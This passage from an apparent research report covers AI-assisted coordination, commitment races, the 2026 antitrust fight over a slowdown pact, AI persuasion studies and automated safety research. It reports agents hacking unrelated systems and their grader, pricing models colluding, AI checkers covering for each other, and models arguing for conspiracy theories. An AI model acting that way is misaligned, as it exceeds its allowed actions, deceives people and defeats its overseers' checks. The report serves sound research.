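- The gap is too large, and the leader has too little to fear from the laggard to share anything. This matters when ordinary AI advances are so profitable that the laggard would keep researching however far behind it was.
- Ordinary advances are more profitable still, so no gap works.
- Losing the race costs too little for the leader to pay for certainty.
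- The laggard can profit from secret research.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the pact works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If losing the race is a quarter as bad, the pact doesn't work whatever the size of the lead. Secret research is less of a threat when the powerful AI is far off or accidents are likely and very harmful. The pact can then survive even if the leader can't check on the laggard, though in practice some way to detect large-scale cheating would probably be necessary.

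Private information is an obstacle here too. A laggard will exaggerate how close it is to the leader to get better terms, and a leader will exaggerate its lead to give less away. An AI mediator that could test both sides' models confidentially might tell them whether the gap was in the workable range. It could also help them revise the sharing schedule as the gap changed.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first American and Soviet proposals only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries objected, including several that US intelligence had thought could build a bomb within a decade. From 1967 the superpowers added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. Adding another issue made a deal possible, and a good AI negotiator might do the same. But some studies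 find that countries that received civilian nuclear help became more likely to seek weapons, though one also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

The pact would suit some cautious actors better than others, because it guarantees victory to whoever is ahead. A cautious leader would gain time and lose a dangerous rival, while a cautious laggard would give up its own research and trust a possibly reckless leader to build the technology safely. With no rival close behind, the leader would have less reason to cut corners on safety, but it might still do so if it were indifferent or overconfident. The laggard should therefore ask for a say in the leader's safety standards as well as a share of its discoveries.

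## Coordination and binding commitments

A pact like Stafford and Trager's lasts only as long as both states keep to it. AI might help bring willing parties together by finding out confidentially who would join, and help hold them to a joint course by making promises hard to break. Both capabilities would be useful to cautious actors who race only because they fear being left behind, but also to cartels and conspirators.

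### The pacing game

Suppose two laboratories must each decide whether to pace or race. Each laboratory's payoff depends on what both do:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory paces | 4 | 0 |
| Laboratory races | 3 | 2 |

Both laboratories would prefer to pace together, but one that paces alone gets nothing. If the chance that the rival will pace is p, pacing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so pacing is the better choice only if p is more than two thirds. Two laboratories that each put the chance at 60% will both race.

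Talking may not help the laboratories coordinate, because even a laboratory that intends to race would say it was going to pace. Its payoff is 3 if its rival paces and only 2 if its rival races. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about similar games in 1990.

Suppose one laboratory can bind itself to pace if and only if the other does. The other then gets 4 if it paces and 2 if it races, so it paces. The first laboratory no longer risks getting 0.

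The promise works even if racing against a pacer is worth 5 instead of 3. Without the promise, each laboratory would race whatever it expected the other to do. The promise leaves the second laboratory a choice between 4 for pacing and 2 for racing, because its rival stops pacing as soon as it does. But the laboratory that made the promise could now gain by breaking it, since racing while the other paces is worth 5. So the promise has to be binding, and each side has to be able to detect a breach quickly.

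### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

The simplest example, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. In the pacing game, two copies of CliqueBot would both pace. A player who switched to any other program would face a racing rival and get at most 2. But CliqueBot would defect even against a copy that differed only by an irrelevant comment in the code, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out.

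DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), by Andrew Critch and colleagues, shows that two copies cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. It says that if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it had a proof, the system can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

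Programs can also simulate each other. One design paces outright 5% of the time, and otherwise runs its rival's program and copies the result. Two such programs always pace when they meet, because the chain of simulations, which averages 20 runs, ends in one that paces outright. If racing against a pacer scores 5, a rival that always raced would average only 2.15 against this design. With three laboratories, though, each run would start an average of 1.9 more, and the simulations would multiply without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls this a "hydra" and solves it by giving the programs a shared source of random numbers.

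A laboratory could put a short program in charge of one important decision, such as whether a cluster of chips may start a large training run. A rival could read the program, but would also have to verify that the program controlled the chips. A large AI model would be harder to trust with the decision, because nobody can yet prove much about what such a model will do.

Even short programs can be hard to predict. Critch and colleagues found pairs that unexpectedly cooperate and others that unexpectedly defect. They left open what happens when DupocBot meets its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds proof that its opponent will defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues settled the question four years later in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). Laboratories should test such programs thoroughly before letting them control anything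 important.

### Assurance contracts and deposits

With more than two laboratories, the first problem is to find out which of them would join a pact. Suppose there are five. One will slow down if at least one other does, two will if at least two others do, one will only if all five do, and one never will. The first three could form a pact that satisfies them all, but if nobody wants to go first, all five keep racing. An assurance contract solves this by binding its signatories only once enough of them have signed. An AI intermediary could ask each laboratory for its conditions in confidence and announce a pact only if one was possible. If none was, no laboratory would have revealed to the others that it was willing to slow down.

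The contract has to specify how many laboratories must sign before it takes effect. If the number is too low, the signatories may fall behind the laboratories that stay out. If every laboratory must sign, any one of them can block it. For example, the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, never have.

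AI companies have made looser conditional promises, but a rival deciding whether to slow down could not rely on them. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), commits the company to stop competing with and start helping a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The charter names no outside judge of which projects qualify. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic suggested a slowdown might benefit the world if its global peers agreed and there was some means of enforcement.

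Two laboratories could enforce an agreement to pace by each handing over a deposit that an independent AI system will destroy if that laboratory races. If racing against a pacer is worth 5 and pacing together is worth 4, any deposit worth more than 1 makes cheating on a pacer unprofitable, as long as the system catches every breach. If it catches only half, the deposit has to be worth more than 2. Forethought suggests that sufficiently robust AI systems could enforce some parts of a treaty directly. They would react faster than a court, but a false alarm could cost an innocent laboratory its deposit before anyone could object.

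### Experiments with AI agents

Conditional promises of this kind require agents that can predict what a rival's program will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and it was still right 84% of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

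Whether 88% is good enough depends on how common pacers are. Suppose a model is equally accurate about laboratories that will pace and those that will race. If half of all rivals would pace, a rival that the model identifies as a pacer has an 88% chance of being one, so pacing is worthwhile in the first version of the game. If only a fifth would pace, the chance is 65%, just short of the two thirds needed. Newer models would probably do better, but a real rival might write its code to mislead them.

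The researchers then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, revising them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous program. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often but did not do much better than their opponents. Both they and the agents told only to maximise their payoff took only moderate advantage of the cooperative agents.

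Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which the types that earned more became more common, to see which type would last. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, where a player can take coins that cause its opponent to lose more than the player gains, the payoff-maximisers displaced the other two types. The programs also read their opponents' code much less after the first round and relied more on past behaviour. Repeated play can sustain cooperation without anyone reading code, so these results provide little evidence about how much the transparency helped.

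Other agents have cooperated at outsiders' expense. In a 2024 paper, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that language models setting prices in a simulated market soon charged more than competitive prices, though nobody had told them to collude. In a more serious case in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including some belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei writes that the agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. According to Duclaux and colleagues, some ended their own runs to get information for the others.

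Duclaux and colleagues also ran simulations in which programs had only partial information about their opponents. The more the programs could learn, the more they cooperated. Cooperation in this study represents collusion, such as two AI systems covering for each other when one is supposed to be checking the other's work. A laboratory might therefore want its own AI systems to know little about each other, while helping a rival's agents understand the agent that represents it.

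### Threats and commitment races

The same tools can make threats more believable. When a state threatens to sabotage a rival's data centres, the rival may not take the threat seriously if the retaliation would do the state more harm than good. If the state lets a program carry out the attack automatically, the rival has more reason to give in.

Even without threats of violence, whoever commits first can dictate terms. In the pacing game where racing against a pacer yields 5, suppose one laboratory installs a program that paces in 60% of months and races in the rest, as long as its rival always paces. If the rival ever races, the program races from then on. Counting only the long-run average, the rival gets 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4 by always pacing and no more than 2 otherwise, so it accepts. The first laboratory gets 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4, more than the 4 it would get if both always paced.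 This arrangement also leads to more racing than an equal pact would.

The rival could have imposed the same terms by committing first. If both laboratories install such programs at once, neither program gets the constant pacing it demands, and both laboratories end up racing for a payoff of 2 each. Daniel Kokotajlo called this the problem of commitment races in 2019. It gives even people who would rather be careful a reason to hurry, because a rival may fix unfair terms while their laboratory spends six months working out fair ones. Forethought adds that humanity could lock in some choices before it is wise enough to make them.

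### Small groups and cartels

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organise more easily than large ones. Suppose an agreement is worth $100 to a group as a whole and costs $10 to organise. In a group of five, each member gains $20, so any one of them would pay the whole cost, but in a group of a thousand, each gains only $0.10, so nobody would pay it alone. Four AI companies could therefore agree on a limit that suited them long before their hundreds of millions of customers organised to oppose it.

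Members of small groups still have to trust each other, and governments exploit this. The United States offers immunity from criminal prosecution to the first cartel member to confess, which gives every member a reason to confess before the others do. If members could leave deposits with an AI system that destroyed the deposit of anyone who confessed, fewer would come forward. No court would enforce such a contract, but the AI system could enforce it without one. Binding commitments could also help people plotting to seize power, since any of them might lose their nerve or inform on the rest.

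However, cheaper coordination could help large groups more than small ones. If AI cut the cost of organising in Olson's example from 10 to 0.05, any one of the thousand members would gain by paying it. The group of five could already organise, so it would only save money. But in practice the cost of organising usually rises with the number of people, and a small group of companies would probably have the best tools first. Giving consumer groups, small countries and legislatures early access would reduce the companies' advantage.

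Providers of a commitment service could also limit the commitments themselves by refusing to enforce threats of harm, requiring every agreement to have an expiry date, and publishing all the agreements they enforce. Publication would do little harm to a safety pact but would undermine a cartel or a coup plot, which depends on secrecy. Expiry dates would limit the damage from hasty or lopsided commitments, but they would also weaken good ones, because laboratories that expected a pact to end in six months might spend the time preparing to race. Plotters could also avoid all these rules by running their own AI model.

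In a commitment race, a laboratory could bind itself in advance to accept only equal terms, pacing exactly as much as its rival does. A rival that knew this could no longer gain by demanding more, and would do best to pace all the time. Critch and colleagues found something similar with some of their programs, which reward cooperation without letting others exploit them. But the laboratory would have to commit before its rival made an unfair commitment. It therefore makes sense for cautious actors to prepare simple, equal commitments early and leave complicated ones until they have had time to study them.

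### The antitrust dispute of 2026

An agreement can still be illegal if it is made public. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that subscriptions are less valuable if the companies agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition.

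The complaint relies on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). It also cites July's open letter from AI company employees (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves on restraint, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules. Public approval of an essay seems thin evidence of such an agreement. A binding promise to slow down if a rival did would be much stronger evidence, so the tools that make coordination credible could also make it easier to prosecute.

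Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to help companies talk to each other, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied that the company did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Some senators had already tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

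The administration was hostile. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits. By October the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, a bid the administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

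Some outside critics were suspicious too. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition was making AI more dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A limit that froze everyone's position would suit the leader whether or not it made anyone safer. To tell a safety pact from a cartel, it could help to check details such as whether the limit slows the leader most, whether outsiders set it, and whether it leaves prices and new competitors alone.

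In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts whether AI companies needed special protection to coordinate a slowdown. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports, without giving a count, that most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from regulators. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. One expert warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

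The American Action Forum, a policy institute, notes that the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, partly because the guidelines did not address AI. The agencies were working on a replacement by July 2026, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

Whether antitrust law permits an agreement depends largely on how courts classify it. They condemn some kinds, such as price-fixing, without considering the reasons for them. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. A proposal in Lawfare would have regulators promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, or have Congress protect it as it already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller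 argues that existing law already allows more joint safety work than participants in the debate suggest.

An agreement to slow down is harder to defend under antitrust law than shared research, because it limits what companies offer their customers. One of the Chamber's experts cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the court did not accept public safety as a reason to suppress competition. The expert concluded that regulators may have no authority to trade competition for safety. This suggests that guidance might protect shared research but not a joint slowdown.

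A law limiting every company's speed would avoid this problem because the companies would not have to agree among themselves. In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. This approach would depend on the government, which had refused to let the companies arrange such restraint themselves.

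## Persuasion

Before a law can limit how fast companies develop AI, someone has to persuade voters and officials to support it. Companies that want to keep racing can try to persuade the same people to oppose it. AI helps both sides, because one system can hold thousands of conversations at once and argue for any position its operator chooses. Experiments suggest AI is little better at arguing for true claims than for false ones unless its developer or operator builds in such an advantage. A large advantage would favour actors who check their claims first.

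### How AI changes minds

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. After three rounds of conversation, their belief had fallen by about 20% on average, and it was still that low two months later. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to theories that are still taking shape.

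AI can also change political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. A typical conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale of agreement. With GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than one point. The most persuasive of the eight strategies tested was to present a lot of facts and evidence, and each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

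*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments before national elections. Among about 2,300 Americans in 2024, models moved likely supporters of the opposing candidate by 1.5 to 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025, the shift was about 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to real campaigns (Nature Asia, 2025).

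By 2026, AI was more persuasive than human experts, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters who had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and the AI by 12.9. In a separate test, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21.

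The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. When the researchers limited it to the speed and message length of a human debater, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

### True and false claims

An AI that supplies more claims also tends to supply more false ones. In the 2025 British experiments, GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to give as much information as possible, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%. Lin and colleagues found that models arguing for some candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for their opponents, even when told to be truthful.

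The falsehoods may be a by-product of having to produce dozens of facts, since a model can run out of good ones. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent evidence, it didn't become significantly more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying persuades.

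Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, compared true and false conclusions more directly. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued either for it or against it. Fact-checking rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale:

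| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two rows, the AI was about as good at spreading a false belief as at correcting one. In the third row, telling the AI to be accurate cut the spread of false beliefs by almost two thirds and barely affected the corrections. When the AI was told to promote a theory accurately, it failed to promote it in about 15% of the conversations, often arguing against the theory as it listed the facts. In the rest, it misled people with true statements, for instance by leaving out context.

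A developer can also build the constraint into the model. GPT-5.2 usually ignored instructions to promote a theory and argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points. The other three recent models mostly complied. The advantage for truth therefore depends partly on the developer's choices, and a reckless developer can choose differently. A few careful companies cannot secure that advantage alone, because others can make freely available models more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, extra steps to select persuasive replies raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o.

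True conclusions did have two other advantages. In the first experiment, arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguments for one moved only 7% that far. People were also more careful about what they would say in public. After an AI argued against a theory, the share who said they would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, while no model that argued for a theory raised that share by more than 9 points. The posts were hypothetical, but if people behave this way online, false beliefs may spread less widely than the effects on private opinion suggest.

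### Persuasion outside experiments

Researchers pay participants to listen, but a real campaign has to attract attention first. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much this matters by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The quiet persuasion moved support for the policy by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

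Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for most users, but a provider with hundreds of millions of users could still affect a close election with a one-point shift. A chatbot that raised the subject unprompted might have a larger effect.

The effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations with AI. The average shift had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. This may not matter to a campaign in its last week, but an actor trying to build lasting support for a safety law would have to keep talking to people.

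*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), an essay on the lack of visible effects outside experiments, cites an American campaign that reported replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted with AI text messages. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% kept the conversation going for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. If each long conversation were as persuasive as Kalla's, the campaign would win over about 36 to 71 people, or 0.04% to 0.07% of those it contacted.

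### When weak appeals become worth sending

A message is worth sending if its chance of success exceeds the cost of the contact divided by the value of a convert. If a convert is worth $50 and a contact costs $1, the break-even success rate is 2%. If AI cuts the cost to 1 cent, the break-even rate falls to 0.02%, and the campaign in the last example, with its 0.07% success rate, would make a profit.

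Making it cheaper to contact people helps everyone who sends messages, but it changes behaviour most among those whose appeals previously persuaded too few people to be worth sending. Suppose a careful charity wins over 3% of the people it contacts, a swindler wins over 0.1%, and each success brings in $50. At $1 a contact, the charity makes an average of 50 cents per message and the swindler would lose 95 cents, so only the charity sends messages. At 1 cent a contact, the charity makes $1.49 and the swindler makes 4 cents. The charity's profit per message rises more than the swindler's, but the swindler now has a reason to send messages too.

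If there are plenty of swindlers, more will keep joining until the swindle no longer makes money. That happens when crowded inboxes have cut their success rate to 0.02%, a fifth of what it was. If the charity's success rate falls in the same proportion, from 3% to 0.6%, it makes only 29 cents a message, less than it did when contacts were expensive. A general fall in costs can therefore leave careful actors worse off, even if they would have gained had only their own costs fallen.

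An appeal that persuades few people can still be honest. A small group with an accurate but unfamiliar warning might win over only 0.5% of the people it contacts, and at $1 a contact it could not afford to try. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. They also warn that power could shift to the companies that supply the AI, which can decide what positions their models can be used to argue for. That shift matters a great deal for AI policy, because any limit on AI development would apply to those same companies.

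So far, costs have probably fallen much less than a hundredfold. Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI can persuade a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. AI has made the conversation itself almost free, but campaigns still have to pay to get people's attention. Persuasion might now be worthwhile for a campaign that values a vote at $60, but it still wouldn't be for one that values a vote at $5.

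### The price of honesty

An actor that refuses to deceive gives up a means of persuasion that its rivals keep, but Costello and colleagues' results suggest that it loses little when its conclusion is true. An instruction to use only accurate arguments reduced the effect of correcting a conspiracy theory from 12.9 points to 11.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. An actor arguing for a false conclusion would lose far more by being honest, so it has much more reason to lie.

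Checking claims may reduce an AI's persuasiveness more than honesty does. If an organisation's staff had to approve every claim, its AI would send fewer of them, and the AI limited to human speed and length was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one. Automated fact-checking could recover much of this loss, since it takes little time per claim.

Conspiracy theories are also an easy case, because the evidence against most of them is clear. Someone who warns honestly about advanced AI usually has to admit that nobody knows how large the danger is, while a rival can promise there is none.

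Advertising in the 2026 US midterm elections shows there is little pressure to be open about using AI. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for about 90% of the ads, but Democratic groups used them too. The total is still small compared with other political advertising. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) reports about $463 million for Senate races alone in two weeks of the autumn.

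*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) reports that the project had found 164 ads made or altered with AI by early September. Of these, 69% carried no disclaimer about AI, and those ads accounted for 78% of the spending. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of the videos had no disclaimer in October. The true share is probably higher, because ads with a disclaimer are the easiest to identify as AI-made.

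No federal rule requires such a disclaimer, and an ad without one is not necessarily deceptive. Some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, while others made deepfakes, which show people saying or doing things they never did.

Candidates may adopt these tools despite misgivings. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters. He said this was probably the most complicated decision of the campaign, and that it was a way to make people feel heard. He was also far behind in the race, and trailing candidates find it hardest to refuse a tool that might help.

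Being open about persuasion also weakens it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested warnings on 60 British policy questions where AI had previously been persuasive. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced the chatbot's effect on every question by at least 2 points. A label that only identified it as AI made little difference. A campaign could therefore label its chatbot as AI and lose almost no influence, but the label would do little to protect voters. A warning about intent would be more useful to voters, but it would put an honest campaign at a disadvantage unless a rule required every campaign to give it.

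### Defences

Fact-checking can undo much of the damage if it reaches people in time. In the first of Costello and colleagues' experiments, a second AI conversation corrected the false claims that the first had used to promote a conspiracy theory. Belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to almost 6 points below its level before the first conversation. Conditions were close to ideal, though, because the correction came immediately and the researchers told people that the AI had misled them. A fact-checking assistant would also have trouble with an argument that misleads using only true statements.

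More time to think might also help. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages leave people less opportunity to evaluate claims and think of counterarguments. Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages removed its advantage over the best human debaters, but it was still as persuasive as they were. Cautious decision-makers will gain more from this than hasty ones, because they were planning to wait anyway. A legislature that required a week between an AI-assisted presentation and a vote would have time to hear the other side.

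Teaching people about AI may offer some protection as well, as *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found.

A reputation for honesty would be the most useful defence for cautious actors, because it would reward them for checking. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn which AI to trust. Participants discussed five science and reasoning questions with an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they later accepted the reliable assistant's advice 67% of the time and the unreliable one's 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded participants 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%.

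Honesty is an advantage when the audience soon finds out who was right. But people seldom learn quickly whether a warning about advanced AI was right, as with forecasts of rare disasters. A safety organisation could build its reputation on claims that people can check sooner, such as what the next models will be able to do or which safeguards will fail in testing.

### The audience that matters

Most Americans already favour more caution. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said it was developing too slowly. An actor that wants to race therefore has to persuade many more people than one that wants to slow down.

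It would also struggle to reach them. If only 1.7% of people answered its messages, a 21-point shift among those who answered would move national opinion by less than half a point. Large numbers of fake accounts can still make a position look more popular than it is. Tadepalli cites the Midas Project's discovery of hundreds of such accounts arguing against limits on chip exports, but doubts that they changed many minds.

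The same difficulty limits what cautious actors can gain from the public. Raising 64% to 70% would probably matter less than getting some of the 64% to vote on the issue. In October, cost of living and taxes were still the top issues in advertising for federal races, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. Cautious actors may therefore gain more by telling people who already think AI is dangerous which candidates would act and when a vote is due than by telling people that AI is dangerous.

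Cheaper contact changes much less when the audience is officials. Suppose a regulator's decision is worth $1 million to a company and a lobbyist's meeting costs $1,000. The meeting pays for itself if it has even a 0.1% chance of securing the decision, so companies were lobbying long before AI. The regulator also has staff who can check claims and remember who misled them last time, which gives honest actors an advantage they lack with strangers. AI could help small safety groups most here, by preparing briefings that only large companies could once afford. But officials who depend on a company's AI to explain technical questions would give that company an unusual chance to influence them.

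The leaders of AI companies are the smallest audience and can slow development most directly. Persuasion is mainly useful with leaders who underestimate the danger, and even they would probably need results they could reproduce, or a forecast both sides trusted, more than a chatbot that makes 37 claims. They can afford to have every claim checked, and they know whoever sent the chatbot wants them to slow down.

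## Automating research

If the leaders of an AI company decided to slow down, they would need safety research to advance while they waited. AI systems now do a growing share of that research, and also of capability research, which makes models more powerful. Unless someone intervenes, they will probably speed up capability research more than safety research, so automated research may favour hasty actors by default.

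### Clear scores and fuzzy judgements

Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible without breaking it. Audience Intelligence's *The Research Loop* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it about 4 times as fast, according to Winsome Marketing. The task suits AI because the model can make a change, measure the result and try again without asking anyone. Developers can also use automatic tests like these to train models.

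*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task crisp when experts agree on what counts as success. Much capability research is crisp, since it aims at abilities that benchmarks can measure. Safety research contains more tasks that are fuzzy, meaning that reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. For example, researchers want to know whether a powerful model would do something terrible if it could, but they can't safely give it the chance. They test substitutes, such as its honesty in artificial situations, and then have to judge how much the results reveal about its behavior in real ones.

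People often make such judgements badly without noticing, and Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make the errors harder to find. Training an AI to satisfy human reviewers removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves those they miss. AI researchers built on the same model may also repeat each other's mistakes, as forecasters that share a model can. Three studies that find an AI safe may therefore be little more reassuring than one.

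In most sciences, later experiments expose mistaken conclusions. But an error in judging a model safe might be discovered only after the model has been deployed. A cautious laboratory that relied on automated safety research could therefore stop waiting too early, becoming reckless through optimism even though it cared just as much about the danger.

### Safety research that AI can score

In his 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, describes two feedback loops. More capable AI speeds up capability research, which produces still more capable AI. Developers who can use the same systems safely can also speed up safety work, and Carlsmith argues that they should use this second loop to outpace or restrain the first. He counts evaluating risks and restraining development as safety work, so better forecasts and inspections would help too. The second loop is weaker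 in one respect, because making a model safer does not automatically make it better at research, though its developer can trust it with more of the research.

Some safety research also has clear measures of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to reduce ten known kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, checked the model's scores on several benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

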